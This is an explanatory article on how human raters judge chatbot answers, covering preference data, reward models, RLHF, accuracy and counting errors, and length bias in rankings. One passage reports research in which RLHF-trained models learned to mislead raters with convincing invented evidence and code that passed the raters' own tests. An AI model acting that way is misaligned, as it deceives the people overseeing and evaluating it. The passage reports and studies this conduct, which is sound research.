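# How human raters judge chatbot responses: accuracy, length, task fit, tone and confidence

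## How ratings of chatbot answers are collected and used

A chatbot can answer the same question in many ways, and most everyday questions have no answer key that a program could use to mark the answers, so AI developers ask people to judge them. A rater, who may be a paid annotator, an expert or an ordinary user, reads one or more answers to a prompt (the text a user types) and records a judgment. Developers collect thousands of these judgments and use them mainly to train chatbots to produce more of what raters favoured and to rank rival chatbots by how often raters chose their answers.

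A chatbot is built on a large language model (LLM), which first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. At that point it can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Developers turn it into a useful assistant in a second stage, called post-training, which draws on human ratings.

### One prompt, from answers to verdict

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a request for five ideas on how to regain enthusiasm for one's career as typical of what OpenAI's customers were typing at the time. Because a language model picks each word partly by chance, a developer can get two different answers to this request by running one model twice, or by using two models. Answer A might list five ideas in five lines. Answer B might open with some sympathy, give four ideas at a paragraph each, and promise that the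 user will love the job again within a month. The rater sees both answers and has to pick one.

Raters consider five criteria when choosing between the answers. Accuracy is whether the content is right, which includes counting errors such as B's four ideas when the user wanted five. Length matters because an answer can be direct or padded with text the user doesn't need. Task fit is how well the answer does what the prompt asked, in the form and at the level the user needs. Tone is how the answer sounds to the reader, who may find B's sympathy kind or see it as filler. Confidence is how sure the answer sounds, which raters should weigh against how likely it is to be right, and nothing supports B's promise.

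However the rater decides, the result is a short record. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) represents it as four items: the prompt, the two candidate answers, and a label for the preferred one. A collection of these records is called preference data, and it usually doesn't include the rater's reasons.

The choice of answers shown to raters limits what can be learned from their ratings. If both answers always contain the right number of ideas, the ratings can't show whether raters care about getting the number right. Movva and colleagues found this effect in two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose raters had received the same instruction for starting conversations. In PRISM, the answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the topic. In Community Alignment, a single model was instructed to write four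 answers expressing diverse values, and the answers differed in substance, such as whether they mentioned environmental issues.

### From verdicts to scores

Both training and ranking need numbers, and a pile of choices has to become a set of scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

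If answer A has a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, meaning that about 73 raters in 100 should pick A. If the scores are equal, the figure is 50 in 100, and if A's score is higher by 2, it is about 88. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. Whoever computes the scores therefore has to set the zero point by convention.

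In practice, the calculation starts from the raters' verdicts, and a computer searches for the scores that make those verdicts most probable. To rank chatbots, it finds one score for each chatbot that covers all its answers. To train a chatbot, developers build a reward model, a second language model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score for that answer alone. For each stored pair of answers, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model's scores give to the rater's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty, and the model can then score answers that no human has read.

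Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) consists of collecting preferences, training a reward model on them, and then training the chatbot to score well on the reward model. In the last step, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The method, as described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also includes a penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts from its starting version. Without this penalty, the chatbot may find answers that score well on the reward model but that people don't like.

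The formula does not distinguish between raters who are unsure and raters who disagree with each other. A 73 per cent probability that A is preferred could mean that every rater wavers but leans towards A, or that 73 per cent firmly want A and the rest firmly want B. Movva and colleagues point out that standard RLHF does not model such disagreement explicitly.

### Forms of rating

Pairwise choice is the simplest form to explain and to answer. Absolute scoring is harder because the rater has to place a single answer on a scale. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed the PRISM ratings, in which participants scored up to four answers to their own prompt from 1 to 100. The median gap between the best and worst answer in a conversation was 52 points, so people used a good deal of the scale. But one person's 70 may be another's 50, and prompts differ too,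 so the researchers compared answers only within a conversation, where the rater and prompt stay the same.

Strength-of-preference ratings fall between absolute scores and simple choices. The rater says which answer is better and by how much, for instance slightly or greatly. The difference between two absolute scores gives the same information. A simple choice omits it, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

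Raters can produce many comparisons with relatively little effort by ranking several answers at once. A ranking of K answers implies K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Those 36 comparisons are less informative than 36 separate judgments would be, because they all come from one person on one prompt.

Ouyang and colleagues encouraged their raters to declare ties, then dropped the tied pairs when training the reward model. Scale AI, which sells data labelling, includes ties in its public ranking of chatbots. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users choose between "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" and "both bad". Either kind of tie counts as half a win for each side, so two good answers affect the ranking in the same way as two bad ones.

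### Who rates

Contractors receive training and written instructions, and work on a project for weeks or months. Crowdworkers do shorter paid tasks through online platforms, which makes it easier to recruit widely. For example, the 1,396 PRISM participants in the analysis by Chen and colleagues were born in 75 countries. Experts are scarcer and cost more, and developers need them to identify problems that a layperson cannot see. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, compares the judgments of clinically trained annotators with those of lay raters and LLMs.

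The fourth group is users who vote while using chatbots for their own purposes. The best-known website for this is Arena, formerly named Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explained in November 2026 that a user types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, votes, and only then learns which models they were. Arena's *FAQ* adds that votes cast while the names are visible do not count towards the official rankings. Scale AI's version instead interrupts an ongoing conversation to ask for a vote, and one of the two answers comes from the model the user was already talking to.

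Voters of this kind judge answers to their own questions, while a contractor usually judges answers to a stranger's prompt and has to guess what the stranger wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own data. But such voters are not a representative sample of any particular population. Of the users behind Scale AI's ranking, 88.6 per cent had a college degree and the median age was 31. About 60 per cent had taken part in three comparisons or fewer, so a handful of enthusiasts did not decide the result.

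### InstructGPT

Later work modelled its set-up on the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates first took a screening test, which measured, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, with a soft cut-off at 75 per cent.

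The contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to imitate about 13,000 such answers. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor saw between four and nine answers, gave each a quality score from 1 to 7, and ticked yes/no labels, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or made things up. After scoring and labeling the answers, the contractor ranked them. The researchers trained the reward model on these rankings and used it to train the chatbot on about 31,000 further prompts that needed no human labels.

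Two contractors comparing the same pair of responses agreed 72.6 per cent of the time. Members of a second group, hired without a screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3 per cent. The reward model predicted the choices of raters whose judgments it was trained on with 72.4 per cent accuracy, and those of other raters with 69.6 per cent accuracy. It therefore agreed with raters about as often as they agreed with each other.

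The raters still preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, and they even preferred an InstructGPT model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. The researchers described this result as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mainly their contractors and themselves, and made no claim about human values in general.

### What raters are told, what they say and what they reward

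Raters sometimes have hardly any instructions to apply. In one of its early data collections, Anthropic largely let crowdworkers follow their own intuitions about what "helpful" meant, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025). OpenAI wrote detailed guidance for InstructGPT but changed its priorities between stages. It told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to do the reverse in most cases during the final evaluation. For that evaluation, OpenAI also warned raters against long, rambling answers and told them to ask, in borderline cases, which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

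Before rating any answers, PRISM participants said how important various qualities were to them on a scale of 0 to 100. The list did not include length. Helpfulness averaged 89.6, and factual, informative content averaged 88.7.

Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, controlling for which model wrote them. Of the twelve features they measured, length had the strongest link to participants' ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with a rating 5.56 points higher out of 100. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference (0.05 points), although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80.5.

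This is weaker evidence of self-deception than it looks. Counting cautionary phrases is a crude way to measure safety, and the count was almost unrelated to how safe participants thought an answer was. Participants also found longer answers more factual and informative, so they may have rated them higher partly for their content. When the researchers replaced their word counts with other participants' impressions of each model, people who said they cared more than usual about a quality did give higher ratings to models that others found strong on it.

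The reasons raters write down after choosing are similarly informative but incomplete, so someone who wants to know what a dataset rewards has to analyse the verdicts as well. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, Movva and colleagues checked raters' explanations against features that a program had found to distinguish the two answers. About 60 per cent of the explanations matched at least one of these features, compared with 33 per cent when features were picked at random from those absent in the pair.

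### Human ratings beside automatic checks and LLM judges

Most providers still depend heavily on RLHF from pairwise comparisons but disclose little about how they do it, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026). They now also use other sources of reward besides human judgments. In mathematics and programming, for example, a program can compare the result with a known solution or run tests on the code. Such checks are reliable where they exist. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) states that reward models built on preferences apply almost anywhere but are opaque, while automatic checks need an outcome that a machine can verify.

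For open-ended requests, developers increasingly write a rubric, a list of explicit checks, and have an LLM judge grade each answer against it. This greatly reduces the number of human ratings they need, but it makes training depend strongly on the quality of the judge, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports using rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it replaced the conventional reward model with the model under training, which grades answers using rubrics, and needed only a small set of human annotations.

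Other developers have changed the reward model but kept the human data. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained an LLM as a reward model using the HelpSteer3 preference dataset, synthetic safety data and part of a collection of 140,000 Arena votes. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same mixture. Its reward model reads two answers, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and then scores and ranks them. A vote cast out of curiosity on a public website can therefore help shape a chatbot. Arena tells voters in *How It Works* that it passes some of their feedback to model developers.

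Researchers and developers also still use human ratings to check LLM judges and evaluate finished models. In the study of emotional support, two LLM judges graded 8,930 answers, and the researchers checked those grades against ratings by clinically trained annotators. Despite its automation, DeepSeek returned to human raters to evaluate its finished model on 30 professional tasks in Chinese. Annotators compared its output with that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 without knowing which was which, and judged DeepSeek's at least as good in 63 per cent of cases. They assessed task completion, instruction following, content quality and formatting, but did not rate length or confidence separately.

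## Judging accuracy and counting errors

Accuracy is hard to judge from the answer alone. A rater can see how long an answer is and how it sounds, but a false date looks just like a true one. Checking takes time, and raters often skip it or do too little of it. Counting errors are easier to judge because anyone can check them in seconds.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

To check an answer carefully, a rater splits it into claims, marks the ones that matter to the question, verifies those, and grades each error by its consequences.

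For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write deliberately flawed answers. One answer, about how to deal with stress, recommends ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix, the seminars of a Dr Monty Farquhar, and "Floga", a blend of flute-playing and yoga. Each recommendation is a separate claim. The coffee advice matters most because a reader might follow it and feel worse, whereas searching for the invented doctor would only waste the reader's time. Wu and Aji graded errors by type, treating most invented names and wrong numbers as minor, and wrong facts and suggestions as major. It is better to grade errors by their consequences, since a wrong number in a medicine dose can do more harm than bad advice about television.

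Splitting an answer into sections helps raters find errors that their overall ratings don't reflect. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected 541 chatbot answers to medical questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Their annotators rated each answer as a whole, then section by section. The correlation between the overall accuracy rating and the share of sections with a confirmed error was only −0.39. Among answers with just one or two sections and an error in every section, the most common overall rating was "fully accurate".

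Checking a claim can also end without a clear result. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, gave raters separate labels for inaccurate, unsupported and disputed sentences, and another option for sentences they couldn't confidently assess. Instructions for raters should keep these distinctions, because failing to find a source for a claim is different from finding one that refutes it.

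Raters also need to identify the kind of error. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) separate factual errors from contradictions within the answer and from misreadings of the prompt (which they call "inconsistency"). Suppose a user pastes in an article that gives a bridge's opening year as 1932 and asks for a summary. A summary that gives 1923 misreads the prompt. A summary that gives 1932 in one line and 1923 in another contradicts itself. If the article has the year wrong, a summary that repeats it matches the article but contains a factual error. A rater can find a contradiction by reading only the answer and a misreading by comparing the answer with the prompt, but usually needs an outside source to find a factual error.

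### Counting errors

A chatbot may give the wrong number of letters in a word, state a total that doesn't match the items it lists, offer four ideas when the user wanted five, or write 620 words when the limit was 500. Raters can settle any of these right away by counting, without expertise or an outside source. They will probably miss these errors if they skim, because four ideas look much like five and 620 words look much like 500.

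Language models miscount partly because they process text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, a model therefore never receives "strawberry" as a row of letters. But *CharBench* (2025) reports that performance in counting letters depends more on how often the letter occurs than on how the word splits into tokens. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), models did better on lists of random strings than on the comparison lists, although the random strings took about four times as many tokens per item.

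Language models have no dependable way to keep a running tally, as a person does when counting a long list, though some do form a count. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) recovered the right count almost perfectly from the internal states of small open models from the Llama and Qwen families. A late stage of processing then overwrote it with a fixed wrong number.

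Current models count short sequences correctly but fail on long ones. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models ever longer strings of identical items and recorded the greatest length at which each model still gave the exact total most of the time. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reaching 317. Models were nearly always right up to their limit, but accuracy collapsed beyond it, and many wrong answers were round numbers or were off by exactly 100. Letting models reason before answering did not raise the median, although it typically used 224 times as many tokens. The strings were deliberately monotonous, so these limits don't carry over directly to a list of different ideas, but a round total for a long list is still worth recounting.

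Chatbots have improved unevenly at counting letters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that small open models scored close to chance, with Gemma and Qwen models mostly answering "1" whatever the word. Leading chatbots do better, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows several that correctly counted the r's in "strawberry" in November 2025 and then made mistakes with misspelled or made-up words. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't give an error rate. The paper also presents evidence that developers trained recent models on the strawberry question itself, so a correct answer to it is weak evidence that a model can count letters.

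*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on requests for texts of between 16 and 8,192 words. When the prompt set an exact length, GPT-4o missed it by 31 per cent on average and the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, by 13 per cent. The models did far better with upper limits. The researchers traced the misses largely to the models' inability to track how many words they had written. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the percentages are out of date.

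Zhang and colleagues also had to decide how bad a miss is. They took the relative miss, d = (actual length − requested length) / requested length, and scored exact-length requests as follows:

score = 100 × e^(5d) if the text is too short, and 100 × e^(−2d) if it is too long

A text 20 per cent too short scores 37, and one 20 per cent too long scores 67. The stated reason is that a user can delete surplus words more easily than supply missing ones. If the text is for an online form that cuts it off at the limit, a rater should instead penalise the longer text more.

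### Automatic checks of countable requirements

Programs can do this counting too. The best-known test, IFEval, adds requirements to ordinary prompts, such as writing more than 400 words or using a keyword exactly three times. *SEIF* (2026) describes how scripts then check the answers without human help. IFEval's 25 types of requirement have become too easy, with even some small models scoring above 80 per cent.

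*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced a successor, IFBench, with 58 new types of instruction, such as keeping a fixed ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50 per cent on it. The researchers concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's short list and had not learned to follow such instructions in general. When they used automatic checks as the reward in training, one small model rose from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench. But models trained this way tended to put the requirement before the task. For example, a model asked for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice may follow the rule but give a bad recipe.

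A script can confirm that a list has five items, but a human rater still has to read the answer to see whether the fifth repeats the second in other words.

People who write these scripts also have to settle questions that instructions for raters may leave open. IFBench reports both a strict result and a loose one. The loose result ignores the first or last line, so a polite introduction need not make a correct answer fail. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), which reworks IFEval's 541 test cases, warns against contradictory demands, such as asking for more than ten sentences in fewer than eight words. Raters need similar rules, such as whether a title counts towards a word limit.

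### Factual errors and overall scores

In 2023, Hosking and colleagues measured how much different errors lower a rater's overall score, using models that are now long outdated. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from four language models and human writers. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten types of error: harmful content, poor fluency, overstepping what a chatbot can do, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong formatting or length, irrelevance, factual error, inconsistency with the prompt, and self-contradiction. A different group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they thought important.

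The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much the overall score fell when each type of error was present. Six of the ten types lowered it. Refusal had the largest effect, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones. The four types without an effect were the rarest, so the experiment can't show whether raters mind them.

Crowdworkers who marked errors agreed less on factual errors (0.64) than on refusals (0.94), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Factual errors take more work to spot than refusals.

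To check that raters were paying attention, the experiment also included some pairs in which one answer belonged to a different prompt. Raters scored the misplaced answer lower over 97 per cent of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked it more often for factual errors and contradictions, which don't depend on the prompt. The researchers suspect that raters form an early impression of an answer, which then affects how they judge each error. Raters may therefore not judge each criterion independently, even when asked to mark them separately.

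### Errors that sound right

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write assertively or cautiously, or in complex or simple language. Crowdworkers marked errors in the resulting 1,500 answers, and the researchers checked 300 of them themselves. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group marked a factual error.

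| Style instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The sample had roughly 60 answers per style, so the difference between 20.3 and 24.6 per cent could be chance. The gap between the two groups is much larger and widens as the answers become more assertive. Complex language had no comparable effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

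Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68). Raters may reward an assertive tone, or good answers may seem more assertive to them, and the experiment can't show which. Either way, a rater should check an assertive answer at least as carefully as a tentative one.

Wu and Aji could measure the effect of errors more directly because they had planted them. For each of 40 general questions, they prepared a correct answer, versions with one minor, several minor or several major factual errors, and versions with spelling or grammar mistakes. Each answer came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. Crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs, and 20 "experts" also judged 200 of the pairs. The experts held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not specialists in the topics.

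The results use the Elo scale from chess, a relative of the Bradley-Terry model in which a lead of 400 points corresponds to ten wins for every loss. Among crowdworkers, the longer answers with several major errors scored 1025 and the short correct answers 970, so crowdworkers would prefer the answer with major errors in about 58 per cent of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. Among experts, the short correct answers scored 1029 and the ones with major errors 892, so experts would prefer the answer with major errors in only about 31 per cent. The expert figures are rough because there were so few expert judgments. A single minor error lowered the longer answer's rating by only 17 points among crowdworkers and 25 among experts, which is reasonable if the error has no serious consequences.

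RLHF can make errors harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using reward models that included one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. Raters had three minutes to judge each answer and earned twice as much for a correct judgment as for a wrong one. After RLHF, they approved 9.4 percentage points more of the answers, though the share of correct answers barely rose. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, raters approved 46.7 per cent of the answers before training and 70.2 per cent after.

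On programming problems, where raters had ten minutes per problem, the same share rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. The researchers based the reward on two simple tests of each program, chosen to imitate how raters check code.

The raters spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and ran slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. But the wrong answers had become more persuasive, with more convincing invented evidence and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves, and wrong programs now often passed the raters' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models misled raters far less often, which suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning in general. The models were small and the time limits were tight, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings.

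### Experts, search and AI help

Annotators with medical training still missed errors in Cecil and Freedman's study. The first annotators were medical professionals, students training for medical professions, and AI researchers. A single annotator caught only about a fifth of the errors that medical experts or fact-checkers later confirmed, and all three groups did poorly. Some of the missed errors were serious, as the reviewing experts saw a major error in 35 per cent of their initial judgments.

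GPT-5, which the researchers had prompted to look for errors, caught 71 per cent of the errors that the experts confirmed and 80 per cent of those that the fact-checkers confirmed. The comparison favours GPT-5, because its findings helped to determine which sections the reviewers saw, but fresh runs without this advantage also caught far more than a single annotator. The reviewers could be wrong too, since two medical experts looking at the same section agreed 81 per cent of the time, and two fact-checkers 67 per cent.

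Other datasets have similar gaps. For *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), human annotators reviewed possible errors that an LLM had flagged in an existing collection of summaries. Their review raised the number of known errors by 31 per cent and found at least one error in 128 of 500 summaries that had been labelled clean. A benchmark based on a single round of human annotation can therefore penalise a model for finding real errors that the annotators missed.

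Even with a search engine, ordinary raters make many mistakes, though practice helps. Jain and colleagues asked 475 online participants to research 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's chatbot Gemini. Individual raters were right 75.1 per cent of the time, and majority votes were right 80.6 per cent. In a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice, individual accuracy reached 82.7 per cent. An AI checker with web search scored 87.7 per cent. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also reports that, on long factual answers, AI annotators with checking tools came closer to the correct labels than human annotators did.

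People were still more accurate than Jain and colleagues' AI checker on the 280 sentences where its confidence was low. The raters' majority vote had an accuracy of 71.3 per cent on these, compared with 60.5 per cent for the checker. Giving only those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3 per cent.

The researchers then tested ways to help raters with these hard sentences. Showing them only the checker's search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent. When raters also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict, they did better where it was right and worse where it was wrong, with no clear gain overall. Combining evidence-only help with majority votes brought accuracy on the whole set to 91.3 per cent. As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and seeing the checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them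 less accurate than when they worked alone.

AI help produced larger gains in *CANDY* (2025), a study of Chinese misinformation. People judged 58 to 73 per cent of the questions correctly on their own, depending on their education, and 74 to 85 per cent with help from GPT-4o. The 140 questions were not limited to ones the AI was unsure about, which probably explains much of the difference. In a rating project, it is safer to have an AI system suggest possible errors and supply evidence, and to have raters reach their own verdict before they see its conclusion.

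### The cost of checking

Raters may give factual errors little weight because checking takes effort, not because they are indifferent to the truth. The conditions in Hosking and colleagues' study fit this explanation. Raters who marked errors were told to consult Google or Wikipedia and earned 60 pence per pair of answers, while raters who gave only overall scores earned 30 pence and were not told to check anything. Many in the second group probably never knew that an answer was wrong.

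The method may also partly explain the low weight. The regression relied on errors that crowdworkers had marked, and in the second experiment crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors that the researchers found. If they missed a similar share in the first experiment, the regression probably understated how much raters dislike errors they notice.

Other results suggest that raters care about errors once they see them. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the people who marked errors also gave overall scores, and for almost every type of error, their scores tracked the errors more closely than the scores of people who hadn't looked for any. This may be partly because they wanted their scores to be consistent with the errors they had marked. When Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers to judge accuracy separately, short answers with major errors scored almost the same as short correct ones, at 955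 and 963 points. These raters weren't trading accuracy for some other quality, so they most likely missed the errors. Wen and colleagues' raters approved wrong answers even though doing so cost them money.

The objection is therefore largely right about raters' motives, but that doesn't make their ratings more reliable. A reward model is trained on the rating, which is the same whether the rater ignored an error or never saw it. Whoever collects the ratings can make checking less of a burden by paying raters for the time, supplying evidence, and asking them to mark individual claims before giving an overall score. Raters don't need this support for counting errors, which take a few seconds to check.

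## Judging length, directness and padding

Raters often miss factual errors, but they can see at a glance which answer is longer. Judging whether the extra text is worth reading takes more effort. In several large collections of ratings, raters preferred the longer answer more often than not. Anyone who relies on such ratings needs to know whether raters were rewarding useful detail or just length.

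### Useful detail and padding

A response is direct if it answers the question plainly in the first sentence or two. Further detail is useful if the user would be worse off without it, as with a condition, a reason or a warning. Padding is text that adds nothing for the user. A rater can test whether a sentence is padding by asking what the user would lose if it were deleted.

Suppose a user asks, "Can I freeze cooked rice?"

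| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Terse | Yes. |
| Full | Yes. Cool it and freeze it within an hour or two, because bacteria can multiply in rice left at room temperature. Reheat it until it is steaming hot. |
| Padded | Great question! Rice is a staple food all over the world, and many people end up with leftovers. The good news is that you can freeze cooked rice. Cool it and freeze it within an hour or two, because bacteria can multiply in rice left at room temperature. Reheat it until it is steaming hot. In short, freezing is a convenient way to keep cooked rice. |

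Without the sentence about bacteria, the user might leave the pan out overnight and fall ill. The compliment, the remark about staple foods and the closing sentence could all be cut without loss to the user. The padded version is also less direct, because the answer comes only in the third sentence. The terse version is direct and has no padding, but is still worse than the full one for most people. A rater can find padding by checking what is lost when a sentence is deleted, but has to look for omissions separately.

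If two sentences in an answer make the same point, the rater can delete either one without losing the point, but not both. The rater should therefore keep a deleted sentence out while testing whether the next one is needed.

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, turned a stricter version of this test into a benchmark. For each of 304 prompts they wrote a "minimal sufficient answer", which would become wrong or unclear if any token were removed. A chatbot's score is the number of characters it writes beyond that answer. The typical excess varied by a factor of about ten across 76 models. All the prompts need only a short reply: they are empty or vague messages that call for a brief request to clarify, factual questions with a one-word answer, and requests for a single line of code. This standard would be too harsh for most other prompts, and would probably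 reduce the rice answer to "Yes".

### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI published its ranking, SEAL Showdown, in September 2025, along with an analysis of how length and presentation affected the votes. The voters used a chat application that gave them access to many models. They were unpaid volunteers from more than 100 countries who saw the free access as a perk, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

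Users could decline a mid-conversation comparison before seeing either answer. If they accepted, answers from two unnamed models appeared side by side as the models wrote them. After the vote, the application revealed the models' names and continued the conversation from the winning answer, so voters had some reason to choose carefully.

An answer that was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) shorter than the other won 20 per cent of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67 per cent. The figures don't add up to 100 because voters could also declare a tie. Length predicts verdicts much less well when pairs with smaller differences are included. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer answer matches about 57 per cent of human verdicts in both Chatbot Arena and PRISM, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

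Voters also tended to prefer answers with richer formatting and, more surprisingly, answers that took longer to load. Scale AI corrected for all three by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B + w₁ × difference in length + w₂ × difference in formatting + w₃ × difference in loading time)

The computer estimates the weights together with the models' scores, so a model gets no credit for wins that the length of its responses alone would predict. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Arena, had already added length and formatting to its own formula.

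The correction changed the ranking. In the table, a model's rank is one plus the number of models that clearly beat it, so several models can share a rank.

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Loading time only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
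| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and fell furthest when the ranking accounted for length. OpenAI's o3 often used plain text where its rivals used headings and lists, and it rose four places when the ranking accounted for formatting.

The corrected ranking is not necessarily more accurate. If long answers won because they contained more of the information voters needed, the correction unfairly lowers the scores of the models that wrote them. Scale AI also acknowledges that factors it did not measure could explain the link between style and votes.

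In a follow-up test, Scale AI entered GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, and the model ranked lower the more effort it used, with or without the correction for style. This gives some reason to doubt Scale AI's suggestion that voters may have taken a longer wait as a sign of deeper thinking.

### Why longer answers win

Raters may prefer longer answers because they contain more, because length looks like effort, or because raters who skim use length as a cue to quality. Padding can distinguish these explanations because it adds length without content. If raters reward content, padding shouldn't help. If they reward apparent effort, padding should help even when they read both answers closely. If they are skimming, padding should help when they are hurried but not when they slow down.

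The most direct evidence therefore comes from experiments that change an answer's length but not its content. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o answer them. GPT-4o then lengthened each answer while changing nothing else, and shortened the longer version again. Because both versions in a pair were rewrites, any oddities from rewriting should affect both. Three paid raters judged each pair and explained their choice. In the 89 pairs that produced a majority, the raters preferred the longer version only 33.7 per cent of the time. Reward models given pairs made in the same way preferred the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time.

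This result counts against the idea that people like length for its own sake, but it has two weaknesses. The published agreement rate implies that all three raters agreed on only about one pair in six, so the preference for the shorter version was not strong. The content was also not quite the same in both versions. In the example Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the longer version of a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a mention of the stress hormone cortisol. It also pompously changes "strengthens muscles" to "muscular fortification", so raters may have disliked the style more than the length.

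These raters had also passed a screening test and had to justify every choice, so they were less likely to skim. The experiment shows what people choose when they read with some care, and casual voters may behave differently.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that careful raters do not simply pick the longer text. Practising lawyers compared pairs of legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality. The better document was almost always the longer one, so choosing by length alone would have matched the intended order nearly every time. The lawyers matched it in only 66.9 per cent of their judgments. Because length and quality rose together, the comparison can't show how much length contributed to the choices they got right. *tAIfa* (2025) has the same limitation. People rated short AI-written feedback on their teamwork lowest and preferred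 medium or long messages, but the longer messages had room to cover more.

Researchers can test the effort explanation by keeping the text identical and changing only how it appears. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found such a case on compar:IA, the French government's site for comparing chatbots. When a model had already answered the same opening prompt, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which the visitor watched unfold, or showed the stored answer all at once. Excluding ties, the same text won 57 per cent of votes when it unfolded and 29 per cent when it appeared at once. Voters also described it as less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect when it appeared at once.

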